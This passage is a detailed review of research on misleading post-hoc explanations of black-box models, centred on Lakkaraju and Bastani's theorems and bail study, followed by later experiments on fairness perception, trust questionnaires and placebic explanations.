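The proof uses the triangle inequality. If two models give different outputs on some input, a third model cannot agree with both of them there. The share of inputs on which F and G differ is therefore at most the share on which F and H differ plus the share on which H and G differ, for any models F, G and H. This gives four steps:

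1. L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E₊, B₊) + r, by the triangle inequality through B₊.
2. L(E₊, B₊) = L(E′, B₊) + a, by the definition of a.
3. L(E′, B₊) ≤ L(E, B₊), because E′ is the best explanation of B₊ and E is another candidate.
4. L(E, B₊) ≤ L(E, B) + r, by the triangle inequality through B.

Together they give L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2r + a. If the right-hand side is at most τ, the user tolerates the error of E₊. Since E₊ is also acceptable, Ô(E₊) = 1, while Ô*(B) = 0.

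Suppose L(E, B) = 0.02, r = 0.01 and a = 0.01, and consider 1,000 applicants. E differs from the black box B on 20 of them, and B₊ differs from B on 10, so E differs from B₊ on at most 30. E′ imitates B₊ at least as well as E does, so it also differs from B₊ on at most 30. E₊ does worse than E′ by 10 applicants, so it differs from B₊ on at most 40. Adding the 10 on which B₊ and B differ, E₊ differs from B on at most 50 applicants, and its fidelity is at least 95%. The official who tolerates an error of 0.05 would accept it. The true error may well be lower, since the bound assumes that the disagreements never overlap.

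The definition of a used here reverses the subtraction printed by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who give it as L(E′, B₊) − L(E₊, B₊) and say that it is at least 0. But E′ is the best of all explanations of B₊, while E₊ is the best of the acceptable ones only, so E′ cannot have the larger error and the printed difference cannot be positive. Their description of the quantity as a "gap in fidelity" fits the reversed version. The appendix proof also states that E′ maximises error, where it should minimise it, and its three inequalities combine to limit the error of E in terms of that of E₊, which is the wrong way round. The version published in 2020 conference proceedings contains the same slips. The theorem is correct, as the four steps show.

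The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so although the inequality may fail when r is large, that does not prove that every acceptable explanation is bad. Neither theorem shows how often people encounter misleading explanations in practice, which depends on who writes them and why.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) addresses that question for local explanations. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it, but a bank that has refused a loan has no interest in helping the applicant contest the refusal. When many explanations fit the same decision, the bank can choose the one that suits it, and the applicant cannot tell that it has done so. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner would usually do better to test the decisions directly. Lakkaraju and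 Bastani's second theorem suggests that a similar choice exists for global explanations, since E and E₊ may both have high fidelity but include different features.

A more cautious analyst could report the whole range of possibilities. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) does this for COMPAS by calculating the maximum and minimum reliance on race among well-fitting models in a chosen class. If the range is wide, readers have reason not to draw conclusions from whichever model happened to be published.

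### Almost the same decisions, opposite verdicts

The condition required for the second theorem also creates a difficulty for Ô*. If r is small, B₊ makes almost the same decisions as B without using any prohibited feature. With r = 0.01, the two agree on 990 of 1,000 applicants, yet Ô*(B) = 0 and Ô*(B₊) = 1.

The same thing happens with the explanation, which is also a model and could replace the black box. Suppose 300 of the bank's 1,000 applicants live in the north, and the present model refuses all of them. If the bank used the explanation's rules instead, it would accept only 20 of the northerners, those with modest debts and no missed payments. Ô* would rise from 0 to 1, while the acceptance rate in the north would rise from 0% to about 7%.

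Anyone who judges models by their outcomes has to give such a pair nearly the same verdict, because two models that differ on 1% of cases can differ in accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the contract is to predict default accurately, the black box meets it about as well as its acceptable twin, and an official who trusts the black box because the explanation left out postcode has not made a mistake. If the contract is to accept northerners and southerners at similar rates, the black box violates it and the twin very probably does too, in which case Ô* gives the wrong answer about the twin.

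Small groups are an exception. Ten changed decisions among 1,000 applicants hardly affect the overall figures, but if they all fall in a district with 20 applicants, the acceptance rate there could change by 50 percentage points. A small restriction error is therefore not enough to show that the models treat every group alike.

Someone who cares about a model's reasoning can reply that the two models differ in ways that matter. The 20 northerners with clean records have a complaint against the present model that they would not have against its replacement, however little they affect the average. The models' decisions will also diverge if the correlation between missed payments and postcode weakens. Many people also hold that a decision should not depend on race or address, whatever the results.

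This reply is good when the substitute feature is itself a fair basis for the decision, as missed payments are. It is much weaker when the model uses the permitted features only to infer the prohibited one. Lakkaraju and Bastani themselves describe B₊ as reconstructing the prohibited features internally.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe the extreme case. Suppose a model f(x, z) uses a protected characteristic z along with other features x, and z can be calculated from x as z = g(x). Then f(x, g(x)) gives the same decisions without taking z as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that the rewritten model should be "no less legally suspect" than the original. But it could pass under the feature-based estimate where the original failed.

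They consider such complete redundancy unlikely but find partial redundancy common. In one simulation, they generated hiring data in which past employers had looked only at work experience and women had less of it on average. They then trained a model to hire men and women at similar rates without using gender as an input when making decisions. The model used hair length, which had nothing to do with the job and which few employers would think to prohibit as a feature. It rejected some short-haired women whom an unconstrained model would have hired, and helped some long-haired men.

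Sometimes the restriction error is large, and leaving out a prohibited feature changes many decisions. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes models that estimate the risk of diabetes from age and body mass index. A model that also uses race and ethnicity is more accurate and recommends screening for some patients whose elevated risk the other model misses. The bound in Lakkaraju and Bastani's second theorem is of little use here, because an acceptable model cannot closely match the original. But if users prohibit race, Ô* still favours the model that leaves those patients unscreened.

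Users might change their minds about the prohibition if they knew this. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, asked members of the public, computer scientists and lawyers about models that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Most opposed using race and gender. Support rose substantially among those who first read a short passage explaining that leaving the information out could lead to more black or female defendants being detained. The shift was similar in all the groups. Nyarko and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 100 online workers, in which 21% thought it fair to use race in such a model, and 42% did when the question specified that race made the predictions more accurate.

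Many people, then, prohibit a feature partly because of the outcomes they expect from it. When they learn more, their list of prohibited features can change, and Ô and Ô* change with it even though the model stays the same. The people who did not change their minds may hold the prohibition as a principle, and for them the feature list is a better guide.

### What the framework assumes

The framework makes four simplifying assumptions, which limit how far its results apply to real decisions.

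The first is that trust and trustworthiness are yes-or-no matters. The bank could also use the model only for small loans, or have an officer check every refusal in the north. Neither option fits an oracle that returns 0 or 1. The fidelity threshold is also abrupt. With τ = 0.05, an official accepts an explanation with an error of 0.050 and rejects one with an error of 0.051.

The framework also assumes a single user. If one officer regards postcode as a fair ground for refusal and another doesn't, they have different lists of prohibited features, and the same explanation can persuade one and alarm the other. A researcher who asks 100 officers has to decide what percentage counts as O(E) = 1.

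A third assumption is that the user has only the explanation as evidence. In practice, people also see accuracy figures, charts and the developer's name. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested how much such material matters. Their model predicted that black men would fail the American bar exam and that everybody else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive, but predicting that every candidate would pass would be 94.8% accurate.

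All 83 participants saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's predictions and some information about its developers. One group also saw accuracy statistics, and another saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed which features the model used. Participants who saw everything agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also reported more trust in the model, with an average score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least.

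The groups had only 27 or 28 members each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also doesn't refute the idea that users care about features. Correll and colleagues designed the charts to suggest that the model used grades and test scores, and some participants may have trusted it for that reason. But Ô has no term for the amount of information on the screen, so it cannot predict a change in trust caused by adding information.

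Finally, O* takes only the model as input, without a stated purpose. The bank's model satisfies its accuracy contract but violates its equal-rates contract, and O*(B) has only one value. A researcher therefore has to specify the contract before asking anyone, even an expert, for the correct answer.

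## The bail study: asking people both questions

In an experiment published in 2020, Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether law students who saw only an explanation of a bail model would trust a model that they would reject if they could read the model itself. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must wait in jail for trial, and should release only defendants who will neither flee nor commit another crime. A model can help by predicting who would do either.

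### A model that people could read

Lakkaraju and Bastani recruited 47 law students, 16 of whom claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest at least some familiarity. They showed each student the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, and asked which features a model should use and which it should leave out. The students voted most often to leave out race and gender, and these became the experiment's prohibited features. They voted most often to use previous time in jail and previous failure to appear in court, which became the desired features.

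The researchers then built a black box B that used both prohibited features and neither desired one. It was a short list of if-then rules that anyone could read, and it classified 83.28% of the defendants in the test set correctly.

The rules sort defendants by race first. Among those who are not African American, B labels defendants risky if they have a prior felony and an "active" crime status, and not risky if they have no prior convictions. For African Americans, B does not use the criminal record. It labels a man risky if he pays no rent, and it labels anyone risky who has no live-in partner and did not go to college. Suppose two thirty-year-old men, only one of them African American, both have no convictions, no children, low wages and no rent to pay. B labels the African American man risky and the other man not risky.

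To explain B, Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted MUSE, an existing method that searches for a short list of rules that imitates a given model. MUSE scores each candidate list on fidelity and on several measures of readability, such as the total number of conditions and how often two rules apply to the same case. Lakkaraju and Bastani removed every candidate condition that mentioned a prohibited feature and added a reward for each desired feature that appeared in the list. They didn't need access to B's rules for either change, because MUSE uses only a model's outputs. They had also used MUSE to build B, fitting its rules to the defendants' real outcomes instead of a model's outputs.

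Different settings produced three explanations. E₁ mentions neither the prohibited nor the desired features, E₂ mentions both, and E₃ mentions only the desired ones. E₃ sorts defendants by the current charge and the number of earlier arrests. For example, it labels a defendant risky if the charge is a felony and they have an earlier arrest and once failed to appear in court. A lawyer might have written such a rule, yet E₃ gave the same answer as B for 98.2% of the roughly 8,000 defendants in the test set and differed on only about 144.

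### The question and the answers

Forty-one of the 47 students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either B or one of the explanations, chosen at random, with a warning that explanations show correlations, not causes. They then answered yes or no to "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" and gave their reasons in writing.

| Text shown | Race and gender | Prior jail and failure to appear | Fidelity | Would trust B | Likely count | 95% interval |
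|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B itself** | Shown | Not shown | 100% | 9.1% | 1 of 11 | 0.2% to 41.3% |
| **E₂** | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| **E₁** | Not shown | Not shown | 97.3% | 70% | 7 of 10 | 34.8% to 93.3% |
| **E₃** | Not shown | Shown | 98.2% | 88% | 8 of 9 | 51.8% to 99.7% |

The percentages are from Lakkaraju and Bastani, and I calculated the counts and intervals. Eight of nine is 88.9%, which they seem to have truncated to 88%. This count also matches their headline claim that people were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing E₃ as after seeing B, since 8/9 divided by 1/11 is 9.78. The four groups add up to 40, one short of the stated 41, so one student may have given no usable answer, or one of the published figures may be slightly off.

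The intervals are exact (Clopper-Pearson) intervals. If the true percentage were at the upper limit for B, for instance, a group of eleven would contain at most one trusting student only 2.5% of the time. The intervals are very wide because the groups are so small. It is quite possible that a third of all such students would trust B after reading it, or that only half would trust B after reading E₁.

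The contrast between showing and hiding race and gender is nevertheless clear. Only 2 of the 21 students who saw those features trusted the model, compared with 15 of the 19 who did not see them. If B and E₃ had been equally persuasive, random assignment would have produced a gap this large in the same direction about once in 1,700 experiments.

The evidence that desired features matter is much weaker. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that E₃ won more trust than E₁ because it mentions prior jail and failure to appear. By the same calculation, chance alone would give E₃ a lead at least this large about one time in three.

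Lakkaraju and Bastani's feature-based estimates fit three of the four groups, if a majority counts as trust. The exception is E₁, which contains none of the desired features. Ô(E₁), the estimate of its readers' trust, is therefore 0, but 70% of them trusted the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani still write that the user studies show the estimates to be good. A simpler rule, that people trust the model unless they see race or gender, fits all four groups.

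### Whose verdict is the ground truth?

Because B was readable, the researchers could ask people about the model itself. One group of students saw B, and the researchers used their answers as the value of the ground-truth oracle O*(B). A second group saw an explanation but never B's rules, so B was still a black box to them. The researchers used this group's answers as the value of the trust oracle O(E).

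Both groups answered the same question. Its wording introduced the text as an explanation of a black box, even when the text was the black box itself, so a student who read B's rules could have taken them for an approximation. The experiment measured O(B), the trust people place in the model when its own rules serve as the explanation, and used it in place of O*(B). This probably made little difference, because trust in the model was already very low, but the study could easily have asked about the model itself.

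Even with better wording, this ground truth would still be an opinion. Eleven law students read the rules, and ten of them would not deploy the model. They were better informed than the students who saw only an explanation, but they were still users deciding whether to trust the model. In the experiment, an explanation counts as misleading if it leads people to a decision they would not make if they had read the rules. That effect is worth knowing about, but it does not show that the people who saw the explanation were wrong about the model.

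The two can differ because an informed panel can also be mistaken or change its mind. In Nyarko and colleagues' study, reading about the downside of leaving race out made people more willing to use it. If the law students had read the same thing and reacted the same way, O*(B) might have changed from 0 to 1 without any change in B. The answer of the one student who read B and would still have deployed it counts as an error only because the other ten disagreed.

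E₃ differs from B on only 1.8% of the test cases, so its accuracy on the test set must be between about 81.5% and 85.1%. A contract about accuracy would therefore give no strong reason to accept one and reject the other. The students evidently cared about how the model reasons or how it treats particular defendants. The question did not specify a contract, so each student had to supply one.

### The same people on both sides

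The same students first said which features a model should leave out and then judged the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani built B to violate the students' criteria, then took their disapproval as confirmation that B was untrustworthy. The result does show that the students applied their stated principles to a concrete model, which people do not always do. Taking the feature lists from one group and the verdicts from another would have been more informative. Marking the objectionable features in a list of 37 may also have made the students more alert to race than a court official would be on first seeing the rules.

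The oracles return only 0 or 1, but the study's results are percentages, and Lakkaraju and Bastani state no cut-off for converting them. If O is 1 whenever more than half of the readers trust the model, E₁ and E₃ are both misleading, as they conclude. If the cut-off is three quarters, E₁ is not misleading. If it is nine tenths, none of the explanations is misleading. Even with the cut-off at half, the interval for E₁ extends well below 50%, so a larger group might have given the opposite result.

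No student saw both an explanation and the model, so we can only infer from the difference between groups that anyone was misled. Random assignment makes this inference sound for the average, but it doesn't show which readers of E₃ would have changed their minds on seeing B. Presumably about one in eleven would have trusted B anyway, and by their own standards E₃ was not misleading.

The experiment also tested only one model, a bad one, on one task. Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition of misleading explanations includes those that make a sound model look bad, but an experiment without a sound model cannot detect them. Suppose a model predicts risk from criminal record alone, and an explanation includes race because race correlates with criminal record in the data. Readers who reject any model whose explanation includes race would reject this one too. In the bail study, rejecting the model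 for that reason always gave the answer the researchers counted as correct.

### What survives the criticism

The best defence of the study starts with the gap between 10% and 88%, which is far too large to be due to chance, even with groups of about ten. The students' written reasons also agree with the estimates on the main point, since Lakkaraju and Bastani report that trust depended mostly on whether race and gender appeared in the text.

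Part of the result holds without a ground truth. E₂ and E₃ describe the same model with almost the same fidelity, and random assignment made their readers similar on average. Nine in ten readers of E₂ refused to deploy the model, while nearly nine in ten readers of E₃ would have deployed it. If there is one right answer for B, most people in one of these groups got it wrong, whichever group that was. So the study gives good evidence that a choice between two explanations of similar fidelity can decide whether people trust a model.

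We do have to judge B to say that E₃'s readers were the mistaken ones. The panel's verdict on B is probably right, because B is an easy case. A model that ignores the criminal records of African American defendants and uses whether they pay rent would fail almost any standard except raw accuracy. But many real models have faults that informed people disagree about, and a panel's vote on those models would depend mainly on who was on the panel.

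The study leaves some doubt about what in the texts made the difference. Only one text represented each combination of features, and the texts also differed in other ways. E₃ has eight rules and B has six, and E₃ is organised around felonies and misdemeanours, as a lawyer would expect. The written reasons suggest that race and gender mattered most, but several explanations of each type would have tested this better.

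### Letting people question the model

The six students who did not take part in the main experiment used MUSE interactively. They could ask, for example, how the black box makes predictions for defendants of different races, and MUSE would return rules sorted by race. One of the six (16.7%) trusted the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani note that this is much closer to the 9.1% who trusted B after reading it than to the figures for E₁ and E₃. They propose interaction as a possible remedy for misleading explanations.

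The exact confidence interval for one out of six is 0.4% to 64.1%, so the result is weak evidence. It is also unclear whether interaction caused the improvement. A student who asks about race gets an explanation that mentions race, and 90% of the students who saw E₂, a fixed explanation that mentions race, also distrusted the model. A sound model would have been an important comparison. If MUSE has to sort its rules by race on request, it may return different rules for different races even when the model ignores race, because the groups differ in other respects. Users might then reject the sound model too.

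### Replications and extensions

No direct replication of the bail study appears to have been published as of October 2026, but several later experiments test parts of its conclusion with more people and with other ways of establishing that a model is biased.

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, compared people's trust in a loan model with their trust in a fairer version of it. They ran eleven online surveys with 818 participants, most of them not experts in machine learning. Each participant saw seven loan recommendations with explanations. The original model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. The second version had to approve men and women, and older and younger applicants, at similar rates, which lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.4% to 79.0%. When both models were shown with the same style of display, participants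 trusted the fairer version more, by 0.44 standard deviations.

Another of their experiments kept the biased model the same and changed only the display. One version added interactive charts of how the output would change with each feature, and the other removed the axes to simplify the display. Participants who saw the more complicated version perceived less bias and trusted the model more, by 0.20 standard deviations. Trust therefore depended on the presentation as well as the model. These effects are far smaller than the differences in the bail study, probably in part because both displays still showed applicants' sex. Some participants also thought the fairer model was discriminatory because its features included sex and age, the error that the bail study could not detect.

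The law students who distrusted B could see that it used race. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested what happens when a faithful explanation shows only a proxy for a protected trait. Their 350 participants judged loan applicants with the help of a model that was biased against women. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university, which revealed gender if it was a women's college. The researchers measured bias by comparing acceptance rates for men and women. The model predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time, a ratio of about 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold in American anti-discrimination law.

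Explanations that showed the model using gender helped participants recognise the unfairness, but explanations that showed it using university had no significant effect. Participants became more likely to call the university model unfair after the researchers told them about the bias and which colleges were associated with women. The university explanations were faithful, since the model did use university. Readers can therefore miss a model's defect even when the explanation is faithful, if they do not know what the feature stands for.

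People who notice a prohibited feature do not necessarily make better decisions. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) varied whether explanations highlighted gender or features that seemed relevant to the task. According to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. Schoeffer and colleagues also found that explanations highlighting features that seemed relevant led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotypical errors.

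Correll and colleagues built a model that predicted bar exam results using only race and gender, and they also asked participants to describe its faults in their own words. Of the 28 who saw the least information, 12 mentioned problems with race or gender. Only 3 of all 83 participants partly identified the features that mattered most, and nobody identified them fully. In the bail study, by contrast, the text of B and E₂ stated that the model used race, so readers did not have to discover it.

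A plausible explanation evidently does not always make people more willing to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with predictions from an AI. Some also saw plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. These people were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and participants tended to stay with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about songs and can compare a stated reason with their own, so a bad explanation may give them grounds to disagree. The task also differs from the one in the bail study, because people accepted or rejected single answers instead of deciding whether to deploy a model.

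### What a stronger validation would need

A better test of the framework would set the standard, or contract, before anyone saw a model. For bail, the contract might be that defendants with the same criminal record and current charge are labelled risky at similar rates whatever their race. The researchers could then calculate from the models' outputs which ones met it, or add a known defect to a model. People would still have to choose the contract, but their reactions to a particular model could no longer affect whether it counted as trustworthy.

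To count both kinds of misleading explanation, the test would need several models that keep the contract and several that break it, each with explanations that mention race and explanations that do not. Participants should not have helped choose the prohibited features. Each would see an explanation and decide, then read the model's rules and decide again, so the researchers could see who changed their mind. The researchers would state in advance what share of participants counts as trust. To estimate that share to within ten percentage points, they would need about 100 people per group, roughly ten times as many as in the bail study.

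The decision should also have consequences. The law students' answers had none, because the question about deployment was hypothetical. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw explanations that mentioned gender were more likely to call the model unfair, yet they approved fewer women than participants who saw no explanations did.

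## What people's reports of trust measure

The bail study measured trust with one hypothetical question about deployment. Most studies use rating scales instead. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI rely on questionnaires. Several experiments show that people's answers can change while the model stays the same.

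### Participants, materials and stakes

*Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) sorts the choices behind such a study into five groups: the user, the explanation, the model, the task and its environment, and the study design. To find out whether its officers trust the loan model, the bank would have to decide whether to ask the officers or cheaper volunteers from a website, what to show participants, how to word the question, and whether a bad decision will have consequences for them.

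The choice of participants matters because loan officers have firm ideas about what makes a borrower risky, and volunteers may have none. An explanation that cites missed payments fits what the officers already believe but may mean little to the volunteers.

Participants' answers also depend on how well they see the model perform. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people's trust depended on both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they observed, and that the effect of the stated accuracy could change with the observed accuracy. They measured trust by self-report and by how often people revised their predictions to match the model's. If the bank quotes 90% accuracy and then shows ten applicants, the officers may see no errors or three, depending on which ten the bank picks.

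Explanations can also distort people's impression of a system's accuracy. In an image-classification experiment, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*) found that participants significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) varied what participants did with the system. In the first experiment, some people corrected the boxes that a simulated system had drawn around objects in photographs, while others only marked its answers right or wrong. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. All groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy was constant.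 In another task, people adjusted a list of words that indicated a text's topic, where the right answer is partly a matter of opinion. Here, making corrections did not lower trust or perceived accuracy, and all groups thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was again constant. The tasks also differ in that one uses pictures and the other text, so the cause of the different results is uncertain.

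The wording of the question matters because it affects which comparisons people make. An officer might think poorly of the model and still vote to install it because the current procedure is worse. Another might agree with "I trust this model" while thinking only of its accuracy, but disagree with "I trust this model to treat both districts fairly".

Finally, what a participant's report of trust measures may depend on what the participant stands to lose. Scharowski and colleagues use a common definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A volunteer who will never meet the applicants isn't vulnerable in this sense, and may be reporting only a general impression of the model. Sperrle and colleagues reviewed 21 comparative studies and found that many concerned recommendations or social feeds, where a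 mistake does little harm. They call for studies where more is at stake.

### How researchers build and test a trust scale

The questionnaire researchers use most often is the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA), from 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the AI", and five express distrust, such as "The AI is deceptive". The Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI), from 2023, has eight statements, rated from 1 to 5. Both use several statements because the rating of any single one also reflects something other than trust. Averaging the ratings reduces the influence of these other things, provided that trust is what the statements have in common.

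Researchers often adapt the TPA by replacing "system" with "AI", and seldom check whether the altered scale still works. Scharowski and colleagues tested both scales on 1,485 US residents. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and the AI performed well in one video and failed in the other. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant, or answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The car either drove safely through a city or seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

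The researchers first checked reliability, meaning how consistently people answer the statements in a scale. The usual measure is Cronbach's α. If the k statements in a scale vary equally and have an average correlation of r, then

α = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

The six trust statements that Scharowski and colleagues kept from the TPA had an α of 0.96, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.8 between statements. The four distrust statements they kept had an α of 0.86, or an average correlation of about 0.6. The TAI had an α of 0.95. These values are high, but six rewordings of "I like this AI" would also have a high α, so a high α doesn't show that the scale measures trust.

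The next check was factor structure. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would account for the correlations between statements, and a statement's loading is how strongly it is linked to that factor. The TPA's designers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, which implies a single factor. Confirmatory factor analysis tests such a proposal by comparing the correlations it implies with those in the data. Of the three measures of fit below, RMSEA and SRMR rise as the mismatch grows, and CFI measures how much better the proposal fits than the assumption that the statements are unrelated.

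| | RMSEA (should be below 0.06) | SRMR (at most 0.08) | CFI (at least 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TPA, one factor** | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| **TPA, two factors, ten statements** | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.961 |
| **TAI, one factor** | 0.073 | 0.021 | 0.986 |

A single factor fitted the TPA badly, so the researchers ran an exploratory analysis, which estimates the number of factors from the data. It found two, one for trust and one for distrust. They dropped "I am wary of the AI" because it loaded about equally on both factors, and "I am familiar with the AI" because the factors explained only a quarter of the variation in answers to it. The revised version still fitted poorly in three of the four videos. The TAI fitted well in nearly every respect.

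Convergent validity is the degree to which a scale correlates with other measures of the same thing. The TPA's trust score correlated at 0.93 with the TAI and at 0.86 with questionnaires about trust in a particular situation. The first figure is weaker evidence of convergent validity than it looks, because the TAI's designers drew on the TPA when they chose their statements.

The scores also differed between the good and bad systems, as they should. The good chatbot averaged 4.53 on the TPA's trust statements and the bad one 1.78, and the gap for the cars was nearly as large. But this was an easy test, because almost any question about quality would distinguish a working chatbot from one that claims the sky is brown. The bank's model is a harder case because nobody can see its defect. If the video of the bad car had ended before the car reached the pedestrian, viewers would probably have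 rated it like the good one, even with nothing wrong with the questionnaire.

### Why trust and distrust may need separate scores

Trust and distrust were strongly but not perfectly opposed in the study, with a correlation of −0.67. Distrust was linked mainly to negative feelings (0.46) and hardly at all to positive ones (−0.14). Trust was linked somewhat more closely to positive feelings (0.40) than to negative ones (−0.32).

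One practical reason to measure trust and distrust separately is that low trust can mean two things. Suppose one officer has never used the loan model and another has seen it wrongly refuse loans. Both might score 2 out of 7 on trust, but on distrust the new officer might score 2 and the experienced one 6. The bank should show the first officer some evidence and ask the second what went wrong, but it couldn't tell which officer was which if it measured only trust.

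The older way of scoring the TPA, which reverses the distrust ratings and averages all twelve, also gives people with different attitudes similar scores near the middle of the scale. Somebody who has no strong view of the model and answers 2 to every statement gets 3.7, while somebody who has strong reasons both for and against it and answers 6 to every statement gets 4.3. Scharowski and colleagues advise against the combined score.

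The evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes is inconclusive, as the researchers acknowledge. The TPA's distrust statements are all negative and its trust statements are all positive, so the second factor could partly reflect how people respond to negative wording. The TAI's good fit with one factor doesn't settle the question either, because only one of its eight statements is negative.

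Some apparent mixtures of trust and distrust may also be attitudes to different contracts. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. Separate questions about poems and references would capture this without a distrust scale. The case of the two officers is better evidence that a distrust scale is needed, because they are judging the same model on the same task.

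### Explanations without content

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether an explanation has to contain any information to raise trust. They took the idea from an experiment at a library copying machine. When a researcher with a few pages asked to go first without giving a reason, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed, and when the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% did.

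Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan a day's meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and the system's certainty. No version used an algorithm, since the researchers had written the recommendations in advance.

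| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations** | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| **Agreed that they understood how the app processed the data** | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Chose the salad** | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The researchers ran no significance tests because the groups were small, but random assignment alone would produce a gap at least as large as 2 of 10 versus 9 of 10, in the same direction, only about once in 365 experiments. The evidence that empty explanations work as well as real ones is much weaker. Six people in the real-explanation group strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group, and ten people per group are too few to tell whether that difference is due to chance.

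The placebic text also gave users some information. Users read that they would get the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is worthless, but the group without explanations never saw the promise of the best result. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result, so the promise may account for some of the effect. It less easily explains why eight people thought they understood an algorithm about which they had learned almost nothing.

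Empty explanations sometimes raise people's trust, but they lowered it in the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, perhaps because people can judge a reason about a song more easily than a calorie calculation.

Merely believing that an AI is helping can also affect results. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes this placebo effect on people's performance, and Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that it may have skewed many studies in favour of AI. For studies of explanations, Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing the real explanation with a placebic one as well as with none. If the bank found that officers who read the model's rules trusted it more than officers who read nothing, it would still need a third group, who read a placebic explanation, to know whether the rules or just having some text to read had persuaded them.

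### Prior beliefs and faithfulness

An explanation can also win trust by agreeing with what the reader already believes. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tried to separate this effect from the effect of faithfulness in a study of 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. In one task, participants first classified each of four chest X-rays as showing either pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They then saw an explanation of a model's answer and said, on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, whether they would recommend or reject that model.

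Each explanation consisted of highlighted regions and a score. The highlights were aligned with medical knowledge if they marked the relevant part of the lung, and unaligned if they did not. The score was very high or very low, for example 0.95 or 0.05, and participants learned beforehand that it measured how well the explanation matched the model's behaviour. Han and colleagues call this faithfulness, but they define it as a local form of fidelity, the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same or a similar output. The models were imaginary, and participants were told that each was 97% accurate.

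The average changes in the ratings were as follows:

| Change in the explanation | Students | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned instead of unaligned highlights, high score** | 0.23 | 1.81 |
| **Aligned instead of unaligned highlights, low score** | 0 | 1.11 |
| **High instead of low score, aligned highlights** | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| **High instead of low score, unaligned highlights** | 0.09 | 0.11 |

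Only the first two figures for doctors are statistically significant after correction for the study's 36 tests. The second is more worrying, because the doctors rated the model more than a point higher when the highlights were in the right place, even though the score was low. A low score means that the highlights give little information about how the model works, and the doctors had been told how to read the score.

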